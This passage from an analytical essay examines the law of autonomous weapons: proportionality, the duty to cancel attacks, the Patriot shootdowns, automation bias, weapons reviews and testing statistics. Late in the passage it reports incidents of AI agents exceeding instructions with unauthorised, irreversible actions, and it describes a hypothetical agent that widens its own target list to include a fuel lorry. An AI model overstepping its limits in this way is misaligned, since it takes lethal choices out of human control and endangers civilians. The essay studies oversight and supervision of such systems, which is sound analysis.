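which gives a ceiling of 1.72. The strike at 05:41 would still go ahead. Averaging is reasonable for a bomb that lands at 05:00, because nobody yet knows whether the raid will happen and every military advantage is uncertain to some extent. It is much less convincing for a strike at 05:41, because by then the army has known for 21 minutes that there will be no raid. Under the ICRC's test the officer has to allow for the foreseeable cancellation itself, which brings the ceiling down to 0.6.

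### What could the officer do instead?

The officer could launch later and limit the munition to a shorter search. A Geneva Academy briefing on autonomous weapons recommends limiting every attack in space and time so that people can notice changing circumstances and adjust. If the officer waited until 05:35 and allowed a ten-minute search, the news of the cancellation would arrive before the launch. If the one in five chance of cancellation is spread evenly over the hour, the chance that the air force cancels during the search would also fall from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. But a launcher that drove past at 05:10 would escape, and could be waiting at the crossing when the aircraft arrived.

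The officer could also set the ceiling on civilian harm at zero. There would then be nothing to weigh, so the cancelled raid would no longer affect proportionality. This fits Sassòli's exception for negligible effects. Zając thinks weapons with this restriction would still be very useful at sea and in the air, where there are few civilians. The restriction would cause more problems on land. The launcher would be safe beside any house that might be occupied, aircrews would face more danger, and enemy crews who learned of the rule would have a reason to park in villages.

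A ceiling of exactly zero is also hard to apply. If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone is asleep in a barn, the expected number of deaths is above zero, so the officer would have to decide how small a risk to ignore. Damage to property counts as civilian harm too. Zając would disregard a felled tree in a forest or a pothole in a country road, but a wrecked house clearly matters.

With an update link, the officer could keep the ceiling of two and lower it if the raid is cancelled. Schmitt and Thurnher expect that operators could reprogram a weapon in this way while it is searching for targets. A new ceiling is a short message, so it might get through when the connection is too poor for video. The enemy could still jam it, and the army would need a reliable way to pass on news of the cancellation. The air force may cancel at 05:20 without anyone telling the brigade until 05:50, especially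 if nobody at air headquarters knows that a munition's ceiling depends on the raid.

The officer must also decide what the munition should do if the link fails. If it keeps the last ceiling it received, the enemy's jamming could leave an outdated permission in force. Letting the higher ceiling lapse would be safer. The munition could then accept two expected civilian deaths only if headquarters had confirmed the raid within the past five minutes, and otherwise none. But the enemy could then protect a launcher beside the houses by jamming the link, even when the raid was going ahead and the strike would have been proportionate. Jamming would not protect a launcher in open country, because the munition could attack it without confirmation.

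## Must someone be able to stop the attack, and would they?

With a working radio link, the officer could pass on the news that the air force had cancelled its raid, or recall the munition altogether. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and much of the case against unsupervised weapons rests on this duty. It is one of several precautions, and engineers can build some of them into a weapon more easily than others.

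### Which precautions can engineers build in?

Verifying the target is the easiest precaution, at least for objects that stay military. The munition over the road checks both a radar signal and a thermal outline, which may verify the target better than a tired soldier could in the dark.

Attackers must also choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm. Engineers could program some of this into the munition, for example by making it dive at an angle that throws fragments away from the houses, or wait until the launcher has left the village. But someone has to make the most important choice, whether to use this munition at all, before launch. The ICRC points out that the duty also applies to a choice between two autonomous weapons. If one allows its user to step in quickly and the other does not, the attacker may have to use the first.

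Under a related rule, Article 57(3), attackers who can choose between several targets offering a similar advantage must pick the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians. The munition strikes its first match, so it never compares targets. If three launchers drive up the road in a column, the first may be beside the houses while the third is still among fields. Software could compare them if the camera saw all three, but a munition that waits for a better target may lose the chance to strike any.

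Warnings are harder to automate. Article 57(2)(c) requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A munition could carry a loudspeaker, but a few seconds' notice would not give a family time to leave the house. The officer could broadcast a warning the evening before, but it would have to cover all ten kilometres of road, because nobody knows where the munition will strike. The launcher crews would hear it too, and the need for surprise may well excuse the officer from giving a warning.

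Engineers can also program the munition to call off a strike. It already disarms itself after an hour, and it could hold off whenever its camera detects a person nearby. Such a rule works faster than an officer could, but it covers only circumstances that the engineers foresaw and the sensors can measure. If the two sides agreed a ceasefire at 05:30, or headquarters learned that the launcher was carrying prisoners, the camera's view of the road would not change, so somebody would have to hear the news and send it to the munition.

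The ICRC holds that technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuse do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. These features are relevant when a commander compares weapons, but the commander must still consider what other precautions are feasible.

### Who has to keep watch?

The duty to cancel an attack under Article 57(2)(b) applies once it "becomes apparent" that the attack is unlawful, but the article does not specify who must cancel it or to whom the unlawfulness must become apparent.

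On a strict reading, someone must keep watch wherever that is feasible. In support, the ICRC says attackers must keep the information they need up to date until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. In its view, instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel continues afterwards. An officer who switched off the munition's video at 05:00 could hardly argue later that nothing had become apparent.

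On a more permissive reading, anyone who learns that the attack is unlawful and can stop it must do so, but the law does not require every weapon to be stoppable. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and many guided missiles accept no commands after launch. States do not regard these weapons as unlawful merely because they cannot be stopped after launch.

The ICRC accepts part of this. It would allow autonomous weapons that their users cannot recall, provided each has an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself and a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines is a precedent, as it required certain mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them.

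The UN's expert group has also left room for weapons without constant supervision. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites the group's 2020 conclusion that effective human control "may not necessarily equate to direct, manual control". Limits on the weapon and its surroundings can also contribute to control. But the same passage includes requirements for human-machine interaction, and Puscas emphasises that an interface lets operators step in when events don't go as planned.

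The missile example shows that an attack can be lawful even if nobody can recall the weapon, but not that attackers may ignore a link they have to it. The example is also a poor comparison for the munition, because a person has already chosen what a shell or a cruise missile will hit, while the munition still has to find its target. A supervisor could therefore notice more useful information while watching the munition.

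### What "feasible" means when the attacker chose the weapon

The word "feasible" does not appear in Article 57(2)(b), but the ICRC includes it in the corresponding rule of customary law. Feasible precautions are those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A recall is feasible if the link works at 05:41 and the officer is free to look, but not if the enemy is jamming the link. An officer with twenty munitions in the air might be able to check only two of them.

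This standard would be easy to evade if it applied only after launch. An army could buy munitions without radios and then truthfully say that nobody could have called them off. The ICRC's position prevents this, because it does not accept the choice of an autonomous weapon as an excuse for a missed precaution. One of its examples is a weapon that strikes too fast for anyone to intervene. If a slower weapon would have allowed a person to prevent civilian harm, and using it was feasible, the attacker may have had to use it.

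The word "may" matters because military considerations also count. A constant radio link can reveal where the operator is, and a drone that needs one may require a crew within range of enemy guns. At sea, where only warships are present, a recall would rarely save a civilian, so a commander could reasonably choose a munition that cannot be recalled. But people live beside the road, so there is a strong case for using a drone that an operator can watch and redirect, if the brigade also has one and the enemy is not jamming.

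The duty to choose among feasible means does not clearly oblige a state to buy better munitions. If an army owns only munitions without a communications link, the officer can therefore only tighten the limits on the mission or decide not to launch.

All this assumes that a person who could stop a bad strike probably would. Two accidents in 2003 give reason to doubt it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

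Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the system, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot inherited this mode but works in much more crowded skies, where objects are easier to misidentify.

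On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's software classified objects partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home on radars, were very broad because they reflected the many such missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado also failed to answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, most likely because of a power failure that its crew could not see. The Patriot crew's screen showed it as a missile coming straight at them.

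The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry found that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They also had a poor picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry listed all of these as contributory factors, and said the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

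So people had set too broad a target profile long before the war, and the crew who could have corrected the mistake confirmed it.

According to Hawley, commanders wanted a second check before any launch after this accident. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Two batteries and a command centre mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only for them to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, one fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found the F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

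Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, so this case is unusually relevant to the duty to cancel an attack. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found that there was enough evidence after the launch to stop the engagement. Hawley thinks this was hindsight bias. He believes the crew did what they were trained to do, and doubts they knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. The official investigation also found breaches of standard launch procedures, but according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the published summary gave no details.

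Article 57 protects civilians, so neither accident breached it. But a supervisor who has to stop a munition from hitting a civilian car faces much the same task of noticing, within seconds, that the machine has misread its sensors.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also blamed the way the army operated the system. The protocol was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks better than the war that took place. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Two mistaken shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, which sounds very safe. But with nine genuine engagements, the share of mistakes among all engagements was

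2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 0.18.

Nearly one in five engagements was therefore against a friendly aircraft. A supervisor who rarely sees an enemy has good reason to question every match, but these crews had learned to accept matches without question.

The board recommended more operator oversight and control. But tighter control can weaken a defence. After the second accident, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

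Hawley does not think a person at the console is enough. The military has long required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it, and in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". One general described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. The army later changed its training to include similar incidents and taught crews to question the system, but did not make the training much longer. Similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

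Accident inquiries make supervision look worse than it is because they don't count the times crews correctly held their fire. They can also overstate the crew's role in an accident. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot cases to support a theory that flaws in software development and procurement contribute to military accidents. The over-broad missile criteria fit that theory well.

### Do people trust machines too much?

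Automation bias is psychologists' term for excessive reliance on automated systems. It can lead people to act on a system's bad advice, or to do nothing because the system has not raised an alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice they should accept.

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, which could be wrong, from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some were told that their adviser had been extensively tested, and others were told that testing was still under way.

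The researchers looked for bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Across all these trials, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had been thoroughly tested, which suggests that they paid attention to the quality of the advice.

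Both groups appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of trials with AI advice is

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524.

The analysis covers 516 trials, which seems to be nearly all of them, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected good advice.

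Other recent work also finds that soldiers can be wary of AI. *Black Box Warfare* reports two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real targeting system (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). The personnel showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, the Australian Army Research Centre found that participants might not consider an AI tool's data at all.

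Some experiments point the other way. The Houston Herald describes one in which people reversed about 58 per cent of their target identifications when an AI disagreed with them. That percentage covers only disagreements, so it is not directly comparable with the West Point figures, but it is still high. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* also cites research showing that automation bias increases under the kind of pressure common in war, and a volunteer completing a 12-minute survey for a small course credit is under very little pressure.

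None of these experiments quite matches the officer's job at 05:41. Participants received advice and then made a decision, whereas the officer has to watch a munition that will strike unless someone interrupts it. The main danger is that the officer fails to act, and Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure such failures. Earlier research they cite suggests better technology may make this problem worse, because people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer might well stop looking closely if a munition had been right on its last 200 missions.

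Supervisors also depend on what the software shows them. War on the Rocks (2026) describes targeting systems that filter out the alternatives and show a commander only a single "best" target. An officer who sees a box labelled "launcher, 97 per cent" may never learn that the second most likely match was an excavator. An interface could display both matches, but Puscas warns that attempts to explain AI systems to their operators can add complexity and so weaken control.

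Too little trust in an automated system can also be deadly. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. This danger is smaller if a supervisor can stop strikes but cannot order new ones. An officer who distrusts the munition too much will let some launchers escape, but will not hit anything the munition would have spared. In missile defence, by contrast, people under the incoming missile can die if a supervisor mistakenly orders the system to hold fire.

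### Is a weak safeguard worth keeping?

Much of this evidence fits Trabucco's conclusion that operators may have the least control of anyone in the chain. She writes in Just Security that their power to intervene becomes "more symbolic than substantive" when the interface hides uncertainty or makes the system hard to override. She still regards operators as essential because they are the last people who can end an engagement that is about to break the law.

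Armies can improve supervision rather than drop it as a pretence. A minute was too short for the Patriot crew partly because the army had trained them to fire early, and waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. If people cannot supervise a weapon properly at its normal speed, an army can slow it down or restrict where it operates. The munition could circle for 30 seconds after finding a match and send a picture before it dives. The delay would give the launcher time to move or shoot back, a risk worth taking beside a village but perhaps not in open country.

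A supervisor's moment of inattention can kill people if the munition strikes unless someone objects, but it only loses a target if the munition needs approval to strike. An army could require approval for strikes near houses and let the munition act alone elsewhere. People can still approve a mistaken strike, as the Tornado case shows.

Hawley would reserve automatic operation for situations that need it, such as a mass attack by ballistic missiles, where close human involvement could overwhelm the crew. He wants users to accept that the system can be wrong and to learn from experience when to trust it. His argument makes sense for a ship or base under missile attack. It is weaker for automatic strikes on a road, where the army usually has more time and missing a launcher is rarely an immediate disaster.

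A poor supervisor can still make things worse if commanders rely on supervision to justify taking greater risks. Suppose a one-hour search has a 1 per cent chance of ending in an unlawful strike with nobody watching, and a supervisor would stop 30 per cent of such strikes. The risk falls to

0.01 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.007,

or 0.7 per cent. But if the commander doubles the search time because someone is watching, and the underlying risk doubles too, the result is

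0.02 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.014.

The risk is now 1.4 per cent, higher than for the shorter search with no supervisor. In this example, supervision offsets the added risk of the longer search only if the supervisor stops at least half of the unlawful strikes.

The officer can avoid this problem by setting limits on the area and time of the search as if nobody would be watching, and then keeping watch anyway. With such tight limits, the munition would find fewer launchers, and some commanders will think a good supervisor justifies a longer search. To decide that, they would need to know how often people supervising that weapon under realistic conditions stop a strike that should not go ahead.

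## What changes when the weapon learned its criteria from data or can revise its plan?

Engineers wrote the radar test in the munition over the road as explicit rules about the signal's frequency and pulses. The outline test is a trained model, like the one in the camera-guided drone. Engineers labelled the thermal images that showed a launcher, and a learning algorithm adjusted a large set of numbers in the model until its scores matched the labels.

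A newer kind of system can start from an order in ordinary language. An officer might tell an AI agent to keep enemy air defences away from a river crossing until six, and leave it to work out how. The agent's large language model interprets the order, plans steps, uses tools such as drones and databases, checks the results and tries again.

| | Written rules | Trained model | AI agent with a goal |
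|---|---|---|---|
| What people decide | The exact conditions for a match | The examples, the labels and the score that counts as a match | The goal, the tools and any fixed limits |
| What people can inspect | Every condition, before launch | The data, the labels, the test results, and the model's numbers, which explain little | The instruction and limits beforehand, and a log of the agent's steps afterwards |
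| What the system fills in | Whether a reading meets the conditions | Where the line runs between a launcher and everything else | What the words mean, which steps to take, how much evidence is enough, and when to ask a person |

A lawyer can read the munition's written rules to find out whether a civilian weather radar could trigger it. Written rules can still be bad, as the Patriot's overly broad missile criteria were, but a reader has a chance of noticing. To learn whether the outline model would accept a combine harvester as a target, an engineer has to show it pictures of combine harvesters, and a low score for one does not guarantee a low score for the next. An agent is even harder to test in advance, because the same instruction can lead to different steps on different occasions.

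### Drawing a legal line with data

Labelling can settle legal questions. Suppose some of the engineers' images show launchers that have burnt out. These images qualify for the label if it means "a launcher of this type", but not if it means "a lawful target". Whoever writes the instructions for the labellers therefore helps to decide whether the cheaper munition, which checks only the outline, will attack wrecks.

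Such choices matter more when the target is a person. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, imagine developers who treat the use of prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although many migrant workers use them too. Other developers might train a system to classify groups of armed men as targets in a region where people carry rifles to hunt or celebrate. A lawyer who read the code would find no rule to attack migrant workers or hunters, but the people who chose the indicators have changed whom the system treats as a fighter. This is one reason to count developers among those who decide on the use of force, as Trabucco does.

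Training data can also underrepresent some groups of people. If few wheelchair users appear in the images used to train a system to detect civilians, the system may not detect them, and an attacker who relies on it may think a street is empty. Bruun and Bo argue that the duty of constant care may require armed forces to reduce such bias. More representative data would help, but armies would have to collect more information about local people, which could expand surveillance. For autonomous weapons, Bruun and Bo would limit use to situations that don't depend on judging human activity, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects away from civilians. The ICRC proposes a similar limit, to military objectives by nature.

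The score at which the munition strikes is also more than a technical setting. If the score p is a true probability that the object is a launcher, the expected benefit of striking equals the expected harm when

p × B = (1 − p) × C,

where B is the benefit of a correct strike and C is the cost of a mistaken one. The threshold therefore implies a ratio C/B of p/(1 − p). A threshold of 0.95 treats a mistaken strike as 19 times as bad as a correct one is good, and a threshold of 0.99 makes it 99 times as bad. Norway's "more likely than not" standard would imply a ratio of only one. An engineer who simply picks the threshold with the best test results has chosen a ratio too, perhaps without noticing. In practice, a model's scores may not be true probabilities, so someone also has to check how often objects that score 0.95 really are launchers.

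### When the battlefield differs from the training data

A learning algorithm picks out whatever features separate the labelled examples, which may not be the ones a person would name. If every launcher in the training images stood on a concrete test range and every lorry on a public road, a model could score well by detecting concrete. Its errors would appear only when launchers left the range or lorries drove onto concrete. A model that relies on sensible features may still fail to recognise a snow-covered vehicle if its training data included none. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, call systems brittle when their performance may degrade in conditions absent from the training data.

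Enemies can create such conditions on purpose. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, written by US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough and published by West Point's Lieber Institute, describes a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025. In it, an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the other side's sensors no longer recognise them. The army using those sensors then only loses a target. But if it hastily retrains the model on tanks covered in tyres, the new version might also identify a farm trailer stacked with tyres as a tank.

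Deception can also endanger civilians directly. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, warns that someone could alter a school bus so that a system misclassifies it as a military transport vehicle. An intruder could tamper with the training data. Goussac and Liivoja point out that the resulting errors might not show up when testers try the system under normal conditions.

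Changes on the battlefield can also make written rules fail. If the enemy moves its radar to a new frequency, the munition's radar test stops working. But engineers can read a written rule and predict which changes would make it fail, whereas they mostly have to test a trained model to find out.

### What a weapons review can catch

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Buchan thinks a fairly light review is enough while a state is only studying a weapon, but expects a more thorough one during development. A state that buys a weapon must carry out its own review rather than rely on the manufacturer's assurances.

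More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy. Its lawyers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category.

Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. Reviewers can attach these limits to the approval so that commanders know when to use the vehicle.

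Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, argues that the traditional review leaves out too much. Reviewers normally establish that something is a weapon, check it against specific bans and general prohibitions, such as the one on indiscriminate weapons, and then apply any national policy. They don't usually examine distinction, proportionality or precautions, because they expect the commander to apply those rules in each attack. That makes sense for a rifle, but if software selects the targets, someone needs to check whether it can do so lawfully.

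*A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Copeland, 2025) proposes a way to fill this gap, which Copeland also outlines in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). Reviewers would identify each weapon function that targeting law governs and the standard it must meet. They would then obtain performance data and test the function in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics. They would use the results to determine how much human control the function needs, and confirm who is responsible for it. The process would extend across the weapon's life, with lawyers advising designers at the start, determining whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it, and monitoring it in service. Australia added the functional step to its military guide and in 2024 planned to test it over the next one to two years.

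Reviewers of the munition over the road might test whether an instruction to hold off near people works at dawn, when a sun-warmed wall or a running engine could hide a person from the thermal camera. They could then forbid its use close to houses. But they could not determine whether a particular strike beside two houses would be proportionate, because that depends on facts such as the cancelled air raid. Reviewers also depend on manufacturers, who hold much of the test data and may be reluctant to share it. Goussac and Liivoja conclude that reviews are essential but insufficient, partly because a national review cannot settle how much human involvement international law should require.

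### When an update makes a new weapon

Approval covers the weapon that the reviewers examined. Retraining can correct one error and introduce another, so the old test results may no longer describe the weapon in use. The ICRC says a state must carry out a new review if machine learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. Similarly, under US Army policy, the original legal opinion is no longer valid if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects.

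Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. Making a drone lighter and more fuel-efficient would not require one. He disagrees with states and scholars who want continuous review throughout a weapon's life. His standard is sensible for changes whose effects are obvious, but with a trained model it may be hard to tell which changes are material. Training the model on new images could leave its average error rate the same but cause it to misidentify buses instead of excavators. Someone has to test the update to find out whether it needs a review.

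McKee and Colclough say that forces at war may need to update their weapons within hours, and that the US Army's central office for legal reviews cannot keep up. They suggest letting lawyers in the field do preliminary reviews, or approving a basic system once and letting regional commands review the modifications. In April 2026 the ICRC held an expert exchange in Kyiv on the same problem, according to HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026).

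A brigade lawyer may know the law well but have no test range and no engineer to consult. An army could help by preparing a large set of recordings and testing every update on them, which might take minutes. This would catch many old errors that had returned, but the recordings would not include a trick the enemy invented the day before.

### How much testing can prove

Suppose testers present the munition with n civilian vehicles and it wrongly matches none of them. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 per cent:

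(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a weapon completes n tests without a failure, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate, p, is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, they would have had less than a one in 20 chance of seeing no failures. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

They therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, or about 4,700 trials in total if one fails. Showing a rate below one in 10,000, the rate assumed for the munition when counting false matches on the road, would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also be separate encounters, because 3,000 pictures of the same dozen vans provide much less evidence than pictures of 3,000 different vehicles.

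The hardest condition to meet is that the trials must represent the encounters the weapon will have in use. An army cannot sample vehicles at random from a future war, as a factory can sample light bulbs from its production line. It may not know which country it will fight in, what civilians there drive or how they will behave when they flee. The enemy will also look for situations that the testers missed.

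Let u be the share of real encounters that are unlike anything in the tests. In the worst case, the weapon fails in all of them, so the tests support an upper limit of only

(1 − u) × 3/n + u.

With 3,000 clean trials and a u of 5 per cent, this is about 5.1 per cent. A hundred times as many trials of the same kind would reduce it only to about 5.0 per cent. The weapon will probably do better, but the tests do not show this.

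The officer can reduce u by using the munition only in places and weather that resemble those in the tests. Limits on area and time therefore also make the test results more relevant. Anyone planning to use the munition in a new region should test it on local vehicles first, even if it performed perfectly elsewhere.

### Does anyone have to be able to explain the weapon?

The ICRC does not think good test results are enough. Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning those that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that users cannot direct a weapon in this sense if they are unable to understand, predict or explain what it will do. It says using such a weapon would be "tantamount to blind firing". It is particularly concerned about weapons that can change through learning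 after an attack has begun, and about complex swarms whose behaviour people can forecast only as probabilities. It recommends a treaty banning weapons designed in a way that prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects.

Defenders of opaque systems can reply that measured reliability matters more than explanation. Nobody can fully explain how a human gunner recognises a tank, and the gunner's own account may be wrong. If an opaque munition mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a target and a transparent one mistakes one in 200, banning the opaque munition could lead to more deaths. The rule against indiscriminate weapons concerns whether people can direct a weapon and limit its effects, and none of the three American review questions requires an explanation of how the weapon works.

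Buchan answers that a good record without a sound technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". Three thousand clean trials are unlikely to be pure chance, but the model could have passed because every launcher in the tests stood on warm concrete. A technical explanation can reveal such a weakness before a test does. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja add that reviewers may find it difficult or impossible to assess a system's reliability if they don't know how it turns inputs into outputs.

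Protecting civilians ultimately depends on reliability, but explaining how a model makes decisions helps people judge whether it will stay reliable in new conditions. Explanation adds little for a fixed model that recognises warships in waters where the navy has tested it thoroughly. But when a model is used on an unfamiliar road, knowing which features it relies on may be the officer's only warning that it will fail.

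The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. The ICRC requires "sufficient" understanding, and much of what it wants users to know is practical: how the sensors work, what the target profile is, and how weather, countermeasures and deception might affect the weapon. It compares this to knowing whether a bomb is guided by satellite navigation or a laser, since an enemy can spoof the first and block the second with smoke. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* also bases control first on knowing a weapon's functions and effects. An officer can know these things about a neural network without knowing what each number in it does. If the ICRC wanted a full account of every output, its ban would cover a great many systems that use deep learning, perhaps including some that would spare civilians.

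The case for a ban is much stronger for weapons that continue to learn after activation. The version that strikes may differ from the one people tested, so even a perfect record may no longer apply. An army can avoid this by freezing the model before launch and retraining it between missions. The weapon would lose some ability to adapt during a mission, but reviewers and officers would know which version they were judging.

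### When the system interprets its orders

An AI agent can revise its plan without any change to its underlying model, so freezing the model does not solve the problem. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that such agents take over initiative and interpretation from people. The "kill chain" is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. She focuses mainly on agents that combine intelligence from many sources and help manage a battle, rather than on weapons that fire on their own.

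Davidovic identifies four features that make agents useful to armed forces. Agents take initiative, for example by sending another drone to collect evidence without asking anyone. They interpret loose instructions, such as a request to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. They break a goal into smaller ones and reorder these when the situation changes. They also keep a memory of earlier events. If tree shade altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle last time, an agent might accept lower confidence in its identification this time. People would struggle to tell whether it had made a mistake or had used information they lacked.

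Armed forces are already working towards such systems. Davidovic quotes a US military strategy from January 2026 that calls for AI agents to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's innovation unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, the commercial command system she uses as her main example, has a language-model agent at its core.

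Experience with civilian AI gives reason for caution. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) refers to published incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and took unauthorised, irreversible actions.

Davidovic argues that human judgement must, at minimum, be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. She thinks people will often fail to meet this standard when an AI agent selects the evidence and reinterprets the commander's intent. Decisions made during development and testing are too remote from the result, and people cannot follow the agent's many steps in real time without help from another AI system.

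She also does not think a person's final approval is enough. She compares the person who approves a strike to a prosecutor who signs charges against an innocent suspect because a police officer left out evidence of an alibi.

An agent ordered to keep air defences away from the crossing until six might conclude that the best way to do so is to destroy the lorry that brings the launchers their fuel. The officer who gave the order was thinking only of launchers, and no engineer had tested the system on lorries. With the original munition, people had at least fixed the class of targets, whereas here the agent has widened it.

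Commanders also give human subordinates broad orders and expect them to use initiative. This comparison does little to support the use of autonomous agents, because subordinates are people with legal duties of their own. If a captain decides to attack a lorry, a human has still judged whether it is a lawful target.

Davidovic's standard is harder to apply than it appears, because the explanation depends on what one wants to explain. The officer's order explains why there was a strike on that road that morning, while the agent's choices explain why it hit the lorry. The explanation divides in a similar way for the original munition, since the officer never chose a particular launcher. Yet Davidovic accepts that human involvement can reduce the safety risks of target-recognition software on one-way drones. Her real objection seems to be that agents leave too much for the system to fill in,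 and she acknowledges that how much distance is too much remains a central question in this debate.

She rejects a ban on these agents as unrealistic and recommends new testing methods and stronger oversight. Testing would be difficult because representative trials would have to vary the wording of orders and the agent's memories as well as the roads and weather. She also recommends controls that a language model does not interpret. For example, ordinary code could fix the permitted area, period and target types, and block any strike outside them. The agent could still choose a route or which drone to send, but it could not add lorries to the list of permitted targets.

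Those controls would also have to specify which sensor readings count as evidence of a target and how certain the match must be. Otherwise, the agent could decide that a blurred shape is probably a launcher because shade misled the sensors last time, which would widen the target profile in practice without changing the list. Each choice that people fix in advance makes the agent more like the original munition and reduces what the army gains from its ability to interpret orders.

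## Is judgement exercised in advance real judgement about a particular killing?

Suppose the munition over the road works perfectly. It finds a launcher in open country, with no civilians nearby, and kills the three soldiers inside. The engineers tested the target profile carefully, the officer chose the road and the hour sensibly, and the strike breaks no targeting rule. Yet nobody involved thought about those three soldiers or knew they were there. Some philosophers and lawyers think the earlier decisions provide all the judgement these deaths require. Others think the killing still lacks something that law or morality requires, however good the software becomes.

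### Software as a human decision

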